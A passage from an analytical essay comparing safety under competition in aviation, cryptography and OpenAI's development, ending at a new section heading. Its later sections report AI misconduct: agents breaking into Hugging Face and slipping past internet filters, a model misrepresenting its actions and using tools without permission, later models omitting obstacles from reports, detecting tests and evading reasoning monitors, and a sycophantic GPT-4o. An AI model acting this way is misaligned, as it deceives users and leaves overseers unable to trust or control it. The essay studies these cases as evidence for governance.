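Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was required. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS. The FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about when MCAS could operate.

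In the calculations behind the plane's approval, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. If they did, the failure wouldn't be catastrophic, so the strictest safety standard wouldn't apply. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new plane and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But these employees had to protect the public while their careers depended on a company in a hurry.

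JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. False sensor readings had activated MCAS on both flights.

The second crash is the worse failure of oversight, because the FAA knew about the danger by then. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the plane keep flying. Confidential reporting didn't prevent the second crash either, although a captain had complained to ASRS in November 2018 that the manual gave MAX pilots too little information.

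The most detailed investigation is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee also found intense production pressure and cases where the FAA overruled its own technical experts.

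Democratic staff wrote the report, and a panel appointed by the transport secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound. But if the FAA did follow its procedures, that is also a reason to doubt them.

Competition alone can't explain the 737 MAX crashes, since Airbus was under similar pressure and the A320neo had no comparable disaster. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to avoid new pilot training. The regulator then delegated safety checks to Boeing, and Boeing concealed information from the regulator, which weakened the oversight that might have stopped the company. Rules that bind every competitor don't help much if the regulator relies on each company to reveal and judge its own risks.

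### The reforms by 2026

Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. The FAA also required simulator training. Congress then passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who work on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them.

The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026, was the first airliner to meet all the law's requirements. These include stricter safety assessments and more attention to how pilots behave, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the first crash, to equip existing MAX planes with improved sensor systems and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

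Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that Boeing has regained the power to certify individual planes as safe. That power concerns build quality, which has also been a problem. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Customers have still ordered 1,555 of the MAX 10.

### Why aviation is an easier case than AI

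Aviation has many chances to learn from failure. It had 85 accidents in 2025, most of them nonfatal, and a crashed airliner is almost impossible to hide. An AI developer, by contrast, may be the only one that knows its system has caused harm, and it can often decide whether to disclose it.

The damage from a plane crash is also limited. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people before regulators grounded it, but the rest of the industry could use what investigators learned. Learning from accidents doesn't work for a disaster so large that nobody can correct the mistake afterward.

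Most victims of a plane crash are customers or crew. In the Ahmedabad crash, 241 of the 260 people killed were on the plane and 19 were on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Passengers can't judge a plane's safety well, but airlines need their business, and pilots have a personal reason to report hazards. People harmed by an AI system may have no such protection if they neither use it nor work for its developer.

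Aviation's rules also took decades to build. American authorities have approved aircraft designs since the 1920s, and the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from a long record of accidents involving planes that changed slowly. AI regulators have no comparable record to base a limit on, and developers often replace their models within months.

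## Secret design against public scrutiny in cryptography

A broken cipher, unlike a crashed airliner, may go unnoticed, because an eavesdropper who can read other people's messages has every reason to keep quiet. Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, therefore can't wait for accidents to reveal flaws and have to attack their own designs first. Some have done this inside secret agencies and others in public, often for similar tasks, so closed and open design can be compared unusually directly.

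### What the secret agencies found first

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed this need by letting anyone lock a message with a published key so that only the recipient can unlock it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973.

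Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997 and seems to have made little use of it. The closed agency was ahead on capability, but almost nobody benefited from its lead, and online banking and shopping grew out of the public rediscovery.

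With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), experts working in secret made a widely used product safer. IBM designed the cipher in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts other people's, advised on the design. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons behind the tables it uses to scramble data, and many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in those tables.

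In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted output. It worked well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team had known about the method by 1974, about 16 years before the academics published it, and had chosen DES's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers.

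The designers weren't ahead on everything. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis. The tables gave less protection against it, presumably because the designers hadn't thought of that attack.

The most serious weakness of DES was its short key, which outsiders criticised from the start. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and settled for 56, according to its own internal history. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The cipher's secretly designed tables had held up well, but its useful life ended because of a key that anybody could see was too short.

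### What secrecy missed and what it hid

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret, but the government let five outside experts examine it. The experts reported no significant risk that anyone would break it.

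The experts were probably right about the cipher. After the NSA published it in 1998, academics found attacks on slightly weakened versions but no practical attack on the full one. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had tested a prototype and found a flaw in the part of the system meant to guarantee police access. Users could bypass that part and still use the encryption. The experts' published report had covered only the cipher. An AI company that invites outside evaluators could get a similarly reassuring report if it decides which parts they examine.

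Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, was a worse case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it with three other methods in a 2006 standard. Dual_EC came from the NSA and was roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. The standard did not say where the constants came from.

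Outsiders had therefore identified the danger within about a year, but NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and dropped it in 2014. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

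Attackers may exploit a backdoor that someone else built. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used a version of Dual_EC. Outside researchers concluded that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Dual_EC constant, apparently to decrypt traffic.

The NSA had conflicting aims, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. The NSA's experts could strengthen DES against an attack that was still secret, but the agency also benefited from encryption that only it could break. Outsiders couldn't tell which aim had shaped a given design, so even the agency's good work looked suspicious.

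### A competition to find faults

By then NIST had shown a better way to choose a standard. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose an algorithm for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which would replace DES. It announced in advance that it would judge entries first on security, then on cost and suitability for different hardware. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won.

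NIST accepted 15 designs in 1998 and asked everyone, including the entrants, to attack them. Rivals found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry as soon as its designers presented it at the first conference. After a year of such attacks, NIST picked five finalists, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST wrote in its published report that all five finalists seemed secure enough and that Rijndael offered the best mix of security, speed and flexibility.

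In the race models, developers cut safety because the fastest one wins. NIST gave every team the same deadline, so finishing early gave no advantage, and a team could improve its chances by exposing flaws in the other teams' designs. The teams still competed fiercely, but on how well their designs withstood attack.

In 2003 the NSA, which designs ciphers in secret, approved the publicly vetted AES for protecting top-secret information. A 2018 study commissioned by NIST estimated that the standard had produced at least $250 billion in economic benefits over about two decades, though such estimates depend heavily on guesses about what people would have used instead.

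Openness alone doesn't explain the success of AES, because rival teams and a public authority were also essential. NIST published Dual_EC too, but no rivals had competed to replace it and nobody had to justify its constants. Publication allowed outsiders to spot the problem, but it gave NIST no strong reason to act.

NIST used a similar process to prepare for quantum computers, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A large one could break RSA. In 2017 NIST accepted 69 proposals for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One proposal, SIKE, survived three rounds of review before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack in July 2022 that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

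SIKE's failure did little damage because it was still a candidate. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real internet traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have needed to break both. Still, the case is a reason not to trust scrutiny too quickly. The ideas behind SIKE had been public since 2011 and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997, but experts took 11 years to find it.

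AI models have since been used to find weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of another NIST process, according to The Hacker News (2026), and no software in production needed to change. The model did most of the research itself, while people provided direction, computing power and extensive checking.

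### Whether many eyes make software safe

The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for open software as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, is the best-known counterexample. It was in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used for encryption, and it could expose passwords and keys. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but for two years no one reported the flaw.

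Few people had been paid to review OpenSSL, whose foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time employee. Suppose 1,000 companies would each lose $10,000 from a flaw, and a review that finds it costs $100,000. The review would save them $10 million in total, but no single company would pay for it. This resembles the hazard externality in the race models, because each company ignores the benefit its spending would bring to the others. After Heartbleed, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

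Openness still helped once somebody looked at the code. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently, without needing permission from OpenSSL, and companies could check the repair themselves.

Competition can also speed up repairs. Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several software vendors shared, for example through common code. Vendors released a fix sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also released it sooner when the flaw affected companies in other markets. Competition for customers can't explain this second effect. A likely reason is that any vendor's fix reveals the flaw to attackers, which leaves the others more exposed until they fix it too.

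In a companion study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that a vendor was almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw became public. For example, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance each day of fixing a secret flaw would have an even chance of fixing it within about 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, that falls to about 27 days. Open-source vendors also released fixes faster than closed-source ones.

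These results concern known flaws, and customers can see whether a vendor has fixed them. The results don't show that competition leads vendors to write safer software in the first place. Heartbleed suggests that competition may not have this effect when rivals all depend on the same free component.

### The discoveries of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, using results found by its unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of lattice cryptography depends on how hard it is to find certain points in the grid. Some lattices have extra structure that makes encryption faster and keys smaller but may also help an attacker. NIST's recent standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices.

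One of the papers gives a quantum attack in which the number of steps grows much more slowly than experts expected as each structured part of the lattice gets bigger. As a simplified example, suppose an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the size of each part, and the new one takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps by 2²⁵⁶ for the older attack, but only by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, for the new one.

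This doesn't make the new attack useful, because it needs far more operations to begin with than the simplified formula suggests. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts instead.

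The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic had sent drafts to several of them on 16 November. The group thought that someone would probably improve the attack soon, but couldn't say whether it would ever threaten a real system. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since much smaller quantum computers would break the older methods. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), that it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

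Other experts broadly agreed. Bart Preneel, a former president of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, called the finding "a big theoretical result" in iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, but thought a real threat would require many more surprises. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attempts justify trust in it. Anthropic helps fund NPR, as the article notes, but Vaikuntanathan's view is standard among cryptographers.

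The two weeks of private review drew more criticism. Rumours spread that somebody had broken the encryption used by banks and cryptocurrencies. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure the public. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the secrecy shameful. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Glazer in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, disagrees and blames the people who exaggerated the rumours.

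Public review might have worked just as well for a result this theoretical. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a much stronger quantum attack on lattices, then withdrew the claim about a week later because of a bug (Aaronson, 2024, *That IACR preprint*). In August 2026 three researchers publicly refuted another such claim (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). Private review can keep a false alarm from reaching the public. It makes most sense when a correct result would let someone attack a system in use, because defenders need time to replace that system.

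Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other American agencies disclosed a more serious problem. AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum methods faster, but didn't say which systems the discoveries affected.

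In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are restricting who can see the findings and won't publish their methods.

Withholding an attack on systems that people still use is defensible, but outsiders must then accept the companies' and the government's assessment of the danger. The attack may also not stay secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal such findings from the labs, and two labs reached similar results independently, so a third could too. New standards also can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already stored to read later.

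Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research, which she opposes because rivals could make the same discoveries anyway. She is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her distinction is sound, but developers in the models keep racing because of the same argument about rivals. That argument is much stronger for finding flaws that defenders can repair than for building more capable AI.

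### Why an AI model isn't like a cipher

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Only the key needs to be secret, and users can change it easily. Modern ciphers follow this rule, so publishing one does little harm to its users' security and lets experts look for its faults.

A capable AI model has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Its abilities are in its weights, so a developer that publishes the weights may give those abilities to people who want to misuse them. Publishing a powerful model is therefore closer to publishing an attack on a system in use than to publishing a cipher. Even in cryptography, where openness has the strongest record, researchers often withhold such attacks until defenders have time to respond.

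The lesson carries over better to safety tests and the reasoning behind a developer's safeguards. CIRG asked AI labs to share what they had tried, how much effort they had made and which systems had resisted attack. Publishing a list of failed attacks would help defenders decide what to trust, usually without revealing much to attackers. Developers could publish similar records of their attempts to make a model behave dangerously, although details of a safeguard may sometimes help people get around it.

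Such records would still be harder to interpret than the results of a cipher competition. Cryptographers broadly agree on what counts as a break, and a successful attack usually comes with a proof or demonstration that others can check. Nobody has as clear a test of whether an AI model is safe, so rival teams attacking the same model could disagree about what they found. Time is also a problem, since AES took almost five years to go from announcement to final standard, and few AI models stay at the frontier for a year.

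## OpenAI's path from open non-profit to competing company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. It has since become a closed developer that competes with Google, Anthropic and others, but it still claims the same mission. Among the frontier labs, it is the longest-running test of whether a developer can keep to its mission while competing.

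### From openness to secrecy

OpenAI's founders feared that one company, most likely Google, would control powerful AI. They hoped that an organisation without shareholders would have no reason to keep the benefits to itself. They intended to compete with Google from the start, since Altman had told Musk that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI helped prevent Google from being alone at the frontier, but it did so by adding a competitor to the race.

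The founders didn't intend to publish everything forever. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote in an email that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. So the pursuit of profit can't fully explain the later secrecy.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society, which made keeping up with rivals part of its mission. To avoid a reckless race in the final stages of development, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI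 Safety Risks*). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. The promise also applies only when the rival is ahead, so it doesn't clearly cover two labs that are level, which is when the danger is greatest in the race models. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in November 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

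OpenAI first held back a model for safety reasons in February 2019. It worried that people would use GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already built and released their own copy by August. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm.

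OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and sold access to it instead. In 2023 it left even GPT-4's size out of its technical report on the model, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Outsiders couldn't judge how much each reason had influenced the decision, the same difficulty that the NSA's secret designs caused in cryptography.

### A cap on profits

The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit received about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

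The profit cap was meant to stop a few investors from owning most of the wealth that AGI might create. It did little to make the company more careful, because investors still gained from every extra sale until they reached the cap. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a non-profit founder skimps less because she can't take the savings in cash. OpenAI's investors and staff could take such savings in cash, up to a very high limit.

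The non-profit was supposed to deal with this problem by controlling the company. Its board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

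The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff stay without him. A charity's directors can defend its mission only if the organisation can survive their decision, and OpenAI's employees could find work elsewhere. Competition for skilled workers therefore weakened the non-profit's control, though many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the company was closed even to the directors who were supposed to supervise it.

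### The public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the non-profit with shares but no control. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes months of tense negotiations before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control in October 2025.

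The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, worth $130 billion at the time. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them. One of its committees can stop the release of a model on safety grounds, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. But almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the foundation's judgement was not much independent of the company's.

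The new structure removed the cap on profits. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion and the old rules capped their return at ten times that. If the company produced $100 billion in total, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap, but would receive $26 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If the company produced $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $900 billion under the cap, but would receive $260 billion from the stake. The foundation also has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap. The change therefore gives the foundation more money if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but probably far less if it makes the extraordinary profits for which the founders designed the cap.

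OpenAI's structure wasn't enough to preserve the non-profit's control without intervention by public officials with a duty to protect charitable assets. Such officials usually supervise non-profits lightly, and they might have paid less attention to a smaller organisation than to OpenAI, which was famous and worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep it a non-profit and had enriched themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He sought $150 billion in damages and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival.

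On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims in less than two hours, and the judge accepted its verdict. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the jury found Musk had missed the deadlines for suing, which were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reports that the verdict left a separate antitrust claim unresolved.

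The verdict left the foundation in control, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a charity's founding promise. The donor who sued had a commercial interest in winning. The change he sued over took place in stages, and each stage made it easier to argue that he should have sued earlier.

### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI argues that it couldn't have built its models on donations, and the figures support this. Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is most of what donors ever gave OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, roughly a hundred times the total donations. OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence at the trial that Musk himself had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need large investors.

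This is a good argument for creating the company in 2019 but a weaker one for removing the profit cap in 2025, because OpenAI built both ChatGPT and GPT-4 under the cap. By 2025 it needed far more money, and investors could set conditions. One funding round could shrink from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the cap might therefore have meant falling behind rivals without one.

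Without OpenAI's commercial structure, another company might still have developed the technology. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT and most other language models, in 2017, and Google could pay for large models itself. OpenAI probably needed the commercial structure to lead. Across the field, the structure may have mainly sped up progress, since ChatGPT's success prompted competitors to spend much more.

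The non-profit gained financially too. According to CBS News, two law professors testified at the trial that the company had created about $200 billion in value for it. That money could pay for a great deal of charity, including safety research. But it also gives the foundation a large financial interest in the sales of the company it is supposed to restrain.

### Faster releases and weaker promises

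In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. GPT-4's testers had had months, and one said that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months of testing. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure for the shorter time. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can check more in a day, but mainly for dangers that testers already know to look for.

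The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

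The clause has a reasonable basis, because protecting a second model prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from an unprotected one. But other labs can reason in the same way. If the most careless lab has safeguards rated 2 out of 10, a lab at 8 could drop to 3 and still be more protective, as the clause requires. The requirement about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The clause is the clearest written evidence that competition affects safety at OpenAI, because it explicitly makes the company's safeguards depend on what rivals do.

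A third episode from that April is harder to interpret. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it.

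Companies that compete for users have a reason to please them, and people often enjoy flattery. But a monopoly could have trained on the same ratings, and OpenAI never said that it had rushed. Users could get the mistake corrected quickly because they saw it at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks. The pause covered models meant for release. Standart reports that OpenAI also said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control and safety.

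In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around the filters meant to keep it off the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company also introduced monitoring designed to flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes. Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to move engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

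On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier models. It also used outside tools without asking permission. Anthropic launched a new model the same day, so OpenAI knew that the cancellation could help a rival.

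The cancellation shows that a company under strong competitive pressure can still withhold a product, though several motives could explain the decision. One could be commercial, since an agent that exceeds its permissions and hides what it did is a bad product. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside checks, and the Senate had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for that week. Cancelling was easier because OpenAI had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to launch the next day. Jain attributed the cancellation to OpenAI's own release standards, so the episode doesn't show whether the foundation would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

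OpenAI kept the cancelled model for further training. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's own figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*).

It is less clear how far OpenAI had fixed the safety problems. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been worse than its predecessors, this suggests OpenAI reversed most of the decline. But the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped the earlier release.

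GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so unchanged scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. This was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. OpenAI disclosed these problems itself, and even thezvi gives it credit for that, but it alone decided that they were acceptable.

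### A limit without a number

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. In November, Anthropic's best model was level with GPT-6.2 Astra on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, thezvi notes, although Anthropic had previously trailed. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's claim, because companies release models at different times and Anthropic had delayed work on its own next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

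OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing as a reason for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggested using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

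(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the square root of 2 × 8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has started publishing its progress even though the information is commercially sensitive.

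In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress, so this could help. But perplexity may miss the progress that matters most. Later training can teach a model to use tools or plan long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned honesty and permission rather than text prediction.

Critics mainly object that the proposal isn't binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, and what would happen if one didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman accepted that it was only a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. According to The Tribune's *Human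 control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, a Washington Post report had already noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite public calls for a slowdown, which raised questions about what such commitments meant in practice.

OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement in May 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested limiting the yearly growth of AI capability and creating an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most advanced projects. The 2026 proposal specifies more clearly what to measure but does not include an inspection authority.

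The labs may also be unable to agree on a limit by themselves. Agreements between rivals to limit output can draw scrutiny under competition law, and Felstead warns that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating on safety. He proposes legislation or official guidance to clarify which kinds of cooperation are lawful. If competition law prevented the labs from agreeing, OpenAI would need public authorities to permit a shared pause as well as enforce it.

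## Anthropic's attempt to lead by example

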